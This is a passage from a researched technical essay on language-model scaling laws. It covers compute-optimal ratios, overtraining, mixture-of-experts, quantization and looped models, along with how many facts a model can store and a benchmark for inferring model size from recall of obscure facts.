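Even curves that fit the same training runs well can give very different predictions for larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but in an artificial example where both fits were provably within 1% of the best, the estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

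The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is more reliable, because it depends mostly on slopes in the range where researchers have data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ from those implied by its listed architectures by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also reports a best ratio near 20 for a different collection of text, the Pile. But the ratio is uncertain far beyond the tested range. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

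### Why developers train small models for longer

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. The ratio doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model once people use it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and processing T tokens for users takes another 2NT, so a smaller model saves computation on every token it reads or writes.

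With the corrected constants, the 35B model needs 3.6 trillion training tokens to match the 70B model's loss, so training it takes about 30% more compute than training the 70B model. Running it then takes half the compute and half the memory. The extra training takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and the smaller model saves 70 billion operations on each token it processes afterwards, so it uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens.

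Training a model on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal is called overtraining, and it is now normal for small models. Google's technical report on its open Gemma 3 models (2025) lists 14 trillion training tokens for the 27B model (about 520 per parameter), 12 trillion for the 12B (about 1,000), 4 trillion for the 4B (about 1,000) and 2 trillion for the 1B (about 2,000). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter for the 8B version.

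Overtraining weakens the link between size and ability when comparing models from different developers. One 8B model can be trained on a hundred times as much text as another, and neither parameter count nor file size reflects the difference.

### Where the formula breaks down

In the formula, size and data contribute separately, so an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra data. The formula was accurate in the middle of the grids but wrong by up to several percent at the edges, where models had very little or very much data for their size.

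Errors of a few percent in the loss matter because most of the loss is E, which no model can remove. For Chinchilla, a 2% error in a loss of 1.94 is 0.039 nats, nearly half of the size term.

The team's remedy was to raise the sum of the two shortfalls to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is 1, this is the original formula. Letting k vary reduced the average error for the largest runs in the team's own grid, which were outside the range used for fitting, from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other grid, the error for the largest runs fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. Videau and colleagues also note that the loss still approaches a limit set by model size as the data grow without bound, so the new formula also has a minimum model size, though with different constants.

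*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise describes the original formula as a relatively poor fit. Fitting a separate curve for each model size reduced the squared error to about a sixth of the formula's, though some improvement is expected because separate curves have more constants to adjust. A neural network fitted to the same losses implied roughly the same best split between model size and data as the formula, which again suggests that the split is more reliable than the formula's exact values.

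#### Repeated text

Hoffmann and colleagues had so much text that they trained their experimental models on less than one full pass through it. There isn't always enough text to do this with larger models. They estimate that the best amount of data for a model with 10 trillion parameters is about 216 trillion tokens. If a developer runs out of new text, the obvious option is to train on the old text again.

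Repeating the training text a few times does hardly any harm. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as an equal amount of new text, but the benefit dropped sharply after that. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the formula to models that saw each text once, then uses it to predict the loss of models that saw the same text many times. The actual loss was higher than predicted, and each further pass widened the gap by more than the last. The gap was larger for larger models and for smaller collections of text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that larger collections can be repeated more times, based on a proof for a simpler kind of model and experiments on language models.

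The original formula can't represent any of this, because it doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones and its predicted loss always falls as N grows. It is also very inaccurate when data are very scarce. For a single training token, it predicts a loss of more than 400 nats, while guessing uniformly at random among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a replacement with three shortfalls, which he combines so that the loss never exceeds that of an uninformed guess:

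h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

Here T is the total number of training examples, including repeats, and D is the number of different ones. The last term represents overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data that don't carry over to new text. This term grows with N, so past a certain point adding parameters makes the predictions worse. Larger models therefore do better under a fixed recipe only if there is enough data for their parameters.

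#### Better text

The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on another collection of web pages and on computer code, the best model size and the best amount of data still grew at nearly equal rates in both cases. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by DeepSeek's developers that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

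All five constants therefore depend on the training text and the architecture, so if a developer improves either, the constants and the minimum size change. The 11 billion parameters in the table are at most an estimate of what one architecture needed in 2022 to reach a certain loss on DeepMind's text. Developers have since reached the same benchmark scores with fewer and fewer parameters.

### From loss to task scores

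Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in benchmark scores. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of roughly 1%, but their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 percentage points.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size even though predictions were improving all along, partly because many tasks require a whole series of correct tokens. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If that probability rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05 nats, while the share of correct answers rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. For longer answers, the score stays near zero for most of the improvement and then rises steeply. Giving credit for partly correct answers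 would make the curve smoother. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a careful choice of score removes some of the irregularity in real results, but not all of it.

Average loss can also hide large improvements on a few tokens. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right result from 14% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from about 2 nats to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it was 44% better than the usual method, which relies on the average loss.

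As models grow, some scores level off, some fall, and some fall and then recover. Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, but it scored lower in college mathematics (32% to Gopher's 37%) and econometrics (39% to 43%). Each subject has few questions, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how well losses at small scale predict task scores at larger scale. Scores closely followed a simple trend, a straight line after a mathematical transformation, in only 39% of cases. Scores in the other 61% may still have improved, but irregularly. The paper also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend, which makes it risky to predict a large model's score on a particular task from small ones.

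Loss predicts ability much better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same text had matching abilities whenever their losses matched, even if they differed in size, architecture or vocabulary. In such a comparison, parameters affect ability mainly through the loss, so a smaller model that reaches the same loss through longer training should do about as well on tasks.

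The result doesn't carry over to models trained on different text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that the choice of training data can change task scores even when the amount of computation is the same. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same number of parameters and training tokens. The formula would then give both the same loss, but only the first would be much use to a programmer.

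## Which size counts: total parameters, active parameters, bits or depth?

Scaling laws like Chinchilla's describe a model's size with a single number, N. That is enough for a dense model, because its storage and computation grow together. In other models, the two can vary separately. A mixture-of-experts model stores parameters that it doesn't use on every token, a looped model uses the same parameters several times per token, and quantization changes how many bits each parameter takes up. Researchers can compare such models to find out which abilities depend on storage and which on computation.

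### How expert routing works

Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) has both of its sizes in its name: 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Each layer has 128 experts, and each token goes through eight of them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure, which every layer repeats for every token:

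1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, called the router, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. It converts the k scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. It runs the k experts on the vector and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

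During training, developers add a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Without it, the router can send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the others learn very little.

Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion, or 9%, are active on any one token. Only a sixteenth of its experts run on each token, but the active share is higher because attention and some other components always run. These counts imply that the experts contain about 227 billion parameters and everything else about 8 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs 470 gigabytes of memory, the same as any other model of its total size. But it needs only about 44 billion operations per token, like a dense model with 22 billion parameters.

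### Storage without extra computation

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as the share of experts that a token doesn't use. By this definition, Qwen3's sparsity is 94%. Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained models with sparsity between 0 and 98% on compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. On every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

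A model with fewer active parameters can process more text on the same compute budget, and its inactive parameters give it more room to store what it learns. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in a new set of training runs.

Sparse models can lose their advantage when memory is limited. If total parameters are fixed, more sparsity means fewer active parameters, and Abnar and colleagues found that models with up to about 500 million parameters did best on most compute budgets with no sparsity. Their budgets count only arithmetic, leaving out the memory needed to store inactive experts and the movement of data between chips.

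A lower loss doesn't help equally with every task. Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse at reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage that comes with the question. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the denser models benefit from their extra computation per token, though they say this needs further analysis.

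#### Phone books and shortest paths

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) had already tested recall and reasoning separately with two artificial tasks. In the first, models memorised phone books of between 100,000 and 3 million entries, each with a made-up five-letter name and an eight-digit number. The researchers recorded the largest phone book for which a model gave at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

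In the second task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network that was not in their training data. Extra experts helped little, but accuracy rose with the number of active parameters.

The need to store arbitrary information explains the result for phone books. Arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n inputs take n bits, so a model with c bits per parameter needs at least n/c parameters in total to memorise them. But the router can divide the inputs among K experts, and each expert then has to memorise only about n/K of them. For a million inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, a layer with 100 experts needs about 10,000 active parameters in the expert and another 10,000 in the router. A dense layer needs about a million. (These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

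In path problems, the bottleneck comes before the experts. In the simplest version, a one-layer model has to decide whether two points share a neighbour. The attention part must gather the relevant connections into a single vector before an expert processes it. If the vector is too narrow to hold those connections, no number of experts can recover the missing information. The proof covers only a single layer, so it doesn't establish the same limit for models with dozens of layers.

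Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of either general or mathematical text. Scores on world-knowledge questions again followed total parameters. In mathematics and common sense, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total parameter count, and scores followed active parameters more closely. The larger mixture-of-experts models also had a wider gap between their scores on mathematics problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests they relied more on memory.

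Experts still help somewhat with reasoning. At equal loss, sparse and dense models did about equally well on the reasoning tests, and sparse models could reach that loss with fewer active parameters.

#### When more experts make a model worse

Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. As the total number of parameters grew, training loss fell steadily and scores rose steadily on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. They peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text.

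Active parameters mattered too. At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models with more active experts did better at mathematics. Sparser models scored higher in mathematics when the number of active parameters was small, but denser models scored higher when it was large. Models trained mostly on Python code showed the same reversal on programming tests.

Nakamura and colleagues also had the models answer each GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both this and further training that rewarded correct answers improved the scores, but the models with the most total parameters still did worse than those with an intermediate number.

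A likely reason is that each expert trains on only part of the text. With 8 experts and 2 active, the average expert processes a quarter of the tokens, or about 31 billion. With 256 experts and 2 active, it processes about 1 billion. Adding experts gives the model more capacity to store facts, but each expert trains on fewer tokens.

If this explanation is right, the decline comes from too little training text, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that larger training sets might favour sparser models even for reasoning. Qwen3's 235B model was trained on about 150 tokens per total parameter, so the decline at fewer than 20 tokens per parameter is weak evidence about models of that kind.

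The division between recall and reasoning is also less clear than these experiments suggest. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues call it a memorisation test. Their results are compatible, because extra experts can raise a score while raising it less than the same number of parameters would in a dense model. The evidence is strongest at the extremes, where recall of arbitrary facts follows total parameters and finding paths through unfamiliar networks follows active parameters.

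### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization means rounding each parameter to one of a limited number of levels so that it takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a block of parameters ranges from −0.7 to 0.7. Four bits allow 16 codes, enough for 15 levels spaced 0.1 apart. The software stores a parameter of 0.234 as level 2 and reads it back as 0.2. It also has to store the spacing once for each block. Stored this way, an 8B model takes up a little over 4 gigabytes instead of 16, but has the same number of parameters.

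Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, ran 465 training runs at precisions between 3 and 16 bits, mostly with models of 30 to 220 million parameters. They found that rounding during training affects the loss in much the same way as removing parameters. If the software rounds only the parameters themselves, N parameters of P bits each have an effective parameter count of

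N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where γ is a fitted constant. Using N_eff in place of N in the Chinchilla formula then predicts the loss. Each additional bit helps less than the one before.

Rounding only the parameters saves memory but doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Reducing compute also requires rounding the numbers that pass between layers and the numbers that attention stores about earlier tokens. Each kind of rounding multiplies N by a factor of the same form. If all three use P bits, the effective count is about N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ is now an average, and training compute is roughly proportional to N × D × P.

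Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits is the best precision for any given amount of training compute. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the rounding. Setting γ to about 4 reproduces both results. The table uses this value to compare four models that take up the same space and need the same compute to train on a given text.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Effective parameter count |
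|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | 7.6 billion |
| 16 billion | 8 | 16 GB | 10.3 billion |
| 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | 8.1 billion |
| 64 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 3.9 billion |

The model with the most parameters has the lowest effective count. But if the software rounds only the parameters, the formula implies that a model of a given file size always does better with more parameters and fewer bits per parameter, with diminishing gains. Below 3 bits, this implication goes beyond the evidence. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which covers training at very low precision, also treats using fewer bits as reducing the effective parameter count. Other researchers leave the parameter count N unchanged and add a separate error term for rounding, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026).

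#### Why heavily trained models suffer more

Developers often train a model at 16 bits and round it only afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this raises the loss by

δ = C × (D^a/N^b) × e^(−P/g),

where C, a, b and g are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Each bit removed also multiplies the damage by the same factor.

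A small model trained on a huge amount of text therefore loses more from rounding than one of the same size trained on less. The researchers suggest that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so small changes to them do more harm. More text lowers the loss before rounding but increases the damage from rounding. Beyond a certain amount, the damage grows faster than the loss falls, and extra training makes the rounded model worse.

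This is a practical problem because developers are likely to want small files for the same small models they overtrain. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. One remedy is to train at lower precision from the start, so that the parameters adapt to rounding. But when model size is fixed in advance, the best training precision under the same formulas rises with the amount of training text.

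Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and measured only the loss. Their law therefore doesn't predict how many bits a large model can lose before its mathematics or programming scores fall.

### More computation from the same parameters

A looped model sends each token's vector through the same stack of layers several times before predicting the next token. The extra passes add computation but no parameters, which is the opposite of what extra experts do. Abnar and colleagues therefore describe sharing parameters as a way to get negative sparsity. Unlike longer written reasoning, looping adds no tokens to the text.

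Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro 1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro 2.6B has 48, and both normally make four passes. The table compares them with dense Qwen3 models before any special training in written reasoning. BBH tests difficult reasoning, MATH500 tests competition mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The operation counts are estimates based on the rule of 2N per pass.

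| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 11 billion | 8 billion | 21 billion | 16 billion |
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as efficient. This saves only storage, because the Ouro models with four passes need more operations per token than the dense models they match. A learned component can stop the loop early on easy tokens, and Ouro 1.4B still scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 passes.

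The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of looping, because the models were trained on different data. Qwen3's developers used nearly five times as much text, while Ouro's later training stages contained a large share of mathematics, code and worked answers, which may explain part of its lead on MATH500. Ouro's advantage is also less consistent in versions trained to reason in writing. Ouro 2.6B beats Qwen3 8B on olympiad problems, 76.4% to 75.3%, but loses 50.3% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

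Running one model with different numbers of passes keeps the training data the same. Ouro 1.4B scores 41% on MMLU after one pass, 60% after two and 67% after three or four, then drops to 64% after eight. But its low one-pass score exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the developers trained it for several passes. Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary dense model of about the same size, scores 61% in a single pass.

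*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes separately trained four-layer models that make between 1 and 12 passes through their layers. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth (layers multiplied by passes), so going from one pass to two helped about as much as going from six to twelve. On basic reasoning tasks, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast when depth came from looping as when it came from additional layers.

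#### Storing knowledge and using it

To find out where the gains come from, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on two artificial tasks. The first was to memorise biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. Models of the same size stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they made one pass or four.

The second task was arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Models had to answer a long expression without writing down intermediate results. They needed to know only the results of simple operations on 23 numbers, but had to apply these many times in the right order. The table gives the share of correct answers for expressions with 24 operations.

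| Different layers | Passes | Total depth | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0% |

The four models with a total depth of 12 do nearly the same amount of computation per token, but the one with three layers does far better than the one with twelve. This may be because each step of the calculation uses the same rules. A looped model can learn those rules in one small set of layers, while an ordinary model may have to relearn them in successive layers.

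Looping thus helped most when a model had to carry out many steps but store few facts, and it added no room for new facts. Extra experts had almost the opposite effect. The gain from looping doesn't show up in the total parameter count alone, nor does the gain from extra experts show up in the active count.

| Measure of size | What it tracks | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Room for facts, and memory needed at a given precision | Overstates the computation and often the reasoning ability of mixture-of-experts models |
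| Active parameters | Operations per token in models without loops, and reasoning more closely than the total does | Leaves out facts stored in inactive experts, the memory they need and repeated passes |
| Bits in the file | Memory and download size | Doesn't distinguish a few precise parameters from many coarse ones, or light training from heavy training |
| Depth (layers × passes) | Number of successive steps before each token, which helps with multi-step problems | Extra passes add no room for facts and can lower scores beyond the number used in training |

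## How many facts can a model of a given size store?

A model can't calculate a particular museum's founding year, so it has to store that fact or look it up. If a model must recall F unrelated facts from memory, and each takes b bits to specify, its parameters have to hold at least F × b bits. Specifying a founding year among about 500 possibilities takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so a billion such years take about 9 billion bits. With fewer bits, the model can't have enough different states to represent every possible list of years.

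This floor is low. At 16 bits per parameter, about 560 million parameters could hold 9 billion bits if training could fill every bit with facts. In experiments, training fills only a small fraction of the bits.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that fraction with biographies of invented people. For each person, a program randomly picked a birth date (from 67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), subject (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2). The biographies also give a place of work, but it follows from the employer and so adds no information. Multiplying the numbers of options together and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 47.6 bits per person. Choosing 10 million people from 160 million possible names adds about 4 bits each, for a total of roughly 516 million bits.

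The invented data also make partial knowledge measurable. If a model assigns a probability of one half to the right answer to a 9-bit question, one bit of surprise remains, so the model has stored the other 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the surprise on the words that state facts and ignored filler such as "was born on".

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and used a slightly modernised version of OpenAI's GPT-2 design. Each was trained on between 10,000 and 10 million biographies, with every fact appearing 1,000 times, nearly always in a new wording. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. When the data contained less than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost all of it. At 1.8 bits per parameter, about 290 million parameters are enough for the 10 million biographies.

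With only 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture also mattered more with this shorter training. Removing the feed-forward parts made almost no difference after 1,000 exposures but cut storage by more than a third after 100. Attention can evidently store facts too, but models without feed-forward parts need more exposures to store as much.

Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training had a negligible effect on storage, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At these rates, an 8-gigabyte file holds the most facts at 8 bits per parameter:

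- 4 billion parameters at 16 bits store about 8 billion bits of facts.
- 8 billion parameters at 8 bits store about 16 billion.
- 16 billion parameters at 4 bits store about 11 billion.

Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, so a better one might preserve more at 4 bits.

A model can store a fact without being able to use it. When each biography had a single fixed wording, the models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But the same two researchers had found earlier that a model trained this way can recite a biography and still fail almost every question about it. Varying the wording let models answer questions about the facts without reducing how many they could store.

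### Why other experiments give different figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured capacity on uniformly random data. No part of such data helps predict the rest, so a model can beat chance only by memorising it. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose, then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size.

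Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A model that memorises a random string has to continue text it has already seen verbatim, while one that learns biographies has to connect a name with six facts in any order and in many wordings, and also spends some capacity on the sentences themselves. The amount of training also matters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) stresses that the number of exposures critically affects the measured capacity.

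Similar procedures can also give very different estimates of capacity per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of small transformers. Across the experiments, though, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

The table applies the four figures to a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column assumes 9 bits per fact, as for founding years, and leaves out the capacity needed to learn the names.

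| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Capacity of an 8B model | Number of 9-bit facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 3.2 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 billion bits | 1.8 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 billion bits | 0.9 billion |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 6.3 billion bits | 0.7 billion |

The highest of these capacities, 3.6 gigabytes, is less than a quarter of the model's 16-gigabyte file. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold the attributes of about 336 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could store 14 billion bits at the same rate, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That estimate depends on a guess about how many bits of knowledge 20 billion words contain.

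These are also extrapolations, because the largest model in the biography experiments had a sixteenth as many parameters as an 8B model. A real model can't devote all its capacity to facts, since it also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else that helps it predict text.

### Which facts a model learns

Most facts on the web appear fewer than 1,000 times, surrounded by text that contains little worth knowing. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. Compared with models that saw each fact 100 times without junk, models trained on the mixture stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures, a third as much after 300, and about three quarters as much after 1,000.

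When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful passage, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models had learned to prioritize marked text without being told that it was useful. A website's name at the top of a page could have the same effect. Two models of equal size can therefore store very different numbers of facts, depending on how their developers prepared the training text.

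In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) found a similar dependence on exposure in commercial and open models. For places and institutions with articles in many languages of Wikipedia, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about years. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models gave the founding years of journals more accurately than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns much less accurately than the towns' prominence would suggest. According to Li, this is because citations keep repeating publication details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one article.

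### Testing real models with obscure questions

Li mainly wanted to infer a model's size from the number of obscure facts it has stored. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One easy question is what the capital of Norway is, a harder one is what year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one of the hardest is which country contains Tadekho Hill. Most of the hard questions come from Wikidata, an open database, or the publication records of computer scientists. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could calculate.

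Li used six models, called landmarks, to sort the questions into seven tiers. The first five range from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size isn't public. A question goes into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, and later removed 89 more that were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer. A model's final score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers.

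Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion total parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts 39% for an 8B model and 55% for an 80B model, since every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its score, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3.

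A model's capacity in bits grows in proportion to its size, but its test score grows only with the logarithm of its size. This is because each additional fact a larger model learns tends to be rarer than the last, so questions spread evenly from common to obscure capture less and less of the added knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li give a similar example from Meta's Llama models. The 70B version scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge and the 7B version scored 48.9%, but that doesn't mean the larger model knew only 1.3 times as many facts.

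The test's design also partly explains the neat line. Li sorted questions into tiers by which landmark could answer them, and each landmark is 4 to 15 times the size of the one before. Giving every tier equal weight therefore makes scores rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of size. Leaving a landmark out of the fit, as Li did, doesn't remove its influence on the choice of questions. Li also excluded some open models that refused to answer unusually often or that later training had damaged.

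Some models are still far from the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion, while Tencent's Hunyuan A13B has 80 billion and scores like one with 4 billion. Across open models, size is a good guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall, but a single model's parameter count can differ from the count its score implies by a factor of five or more.

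Li cites similar results from an earlier study of the BLOOM models, in which accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.98. Li also found that size accounted for 90% of the variation in ten open models' published scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. That figure is much less certain than the one for the main test because it is based on so few models.

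### Total and active parameters

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the fit, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41%. Li concludes that all the experts store facts, including those that a given token doesn't use. This agrees with the phone-book experiments, in which recall followed total parameters, and with the biography experiments. In the latter, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only about 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model of the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

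But the gap between 67% and 41% exaggerates the difference. Two independent researchers who reran the first version of Li's analysis noticed that most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. A quantity that barely varies between models can't explain much of the variation in their scores, even if it matters a lot. The gap was much smaller in the typical error when estimating size from the score, which in that version was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters.

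The comparison of errors has the opposite weakness. If nearly all the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, guessing 20 billion every time would usually be right to within a factor of two. The controlled experiments are better evidence that total parameters matter more than active parameters for recall, because the researchers could vary the two counts separately.

### Has recall per parameter improved?

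By one published estimate, capability density on standard benchmarks, which compares the size a model appears to have with its actual size, doubles every 3.5 months. Li tested whether the same holds for obscure facts by adding the release date to the formula:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

Here β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain as much in that time as they would from doubling their parameters. With β₁ at 0.149, the monthly gain would be 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.0129.

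Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033). Over the period, that adds up to about 4 percentage points, whereas the density trend implies 42. The gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data don't rule out slow progress. At the upper end of the interval, models of a fixed size would gain knowledge as if their parameters doubled about every 14 months.

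The flat trend was one of the results that held up best when two independent researchers checked the first version. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the landmarks, and tried different scoring rules. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero in every check. These included scoring that penalised wrong answers, so the flat trend isn't just a result of newer models declining to guess.

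Li fitted the same kind of trend to published scores on other benchmarks. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but by only 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA. Developers have made small models much better at answering science questions without making them recall many more obscure facts.

Li attributes this to the minimum storage that arbitrary facts require. That minimum exists, but the flat trend doesn't prove that models have reached it. Developers may have had little reason to teach small models facts like the founding years of obscure towns. The biography experiments suggest that a small model trained on many rewritten copies of such facts would remember more of them, up to its capacity.

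### Estimating the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li estimates them by running the formula backwards:

N = 10^((score − 0.242)/0.159).

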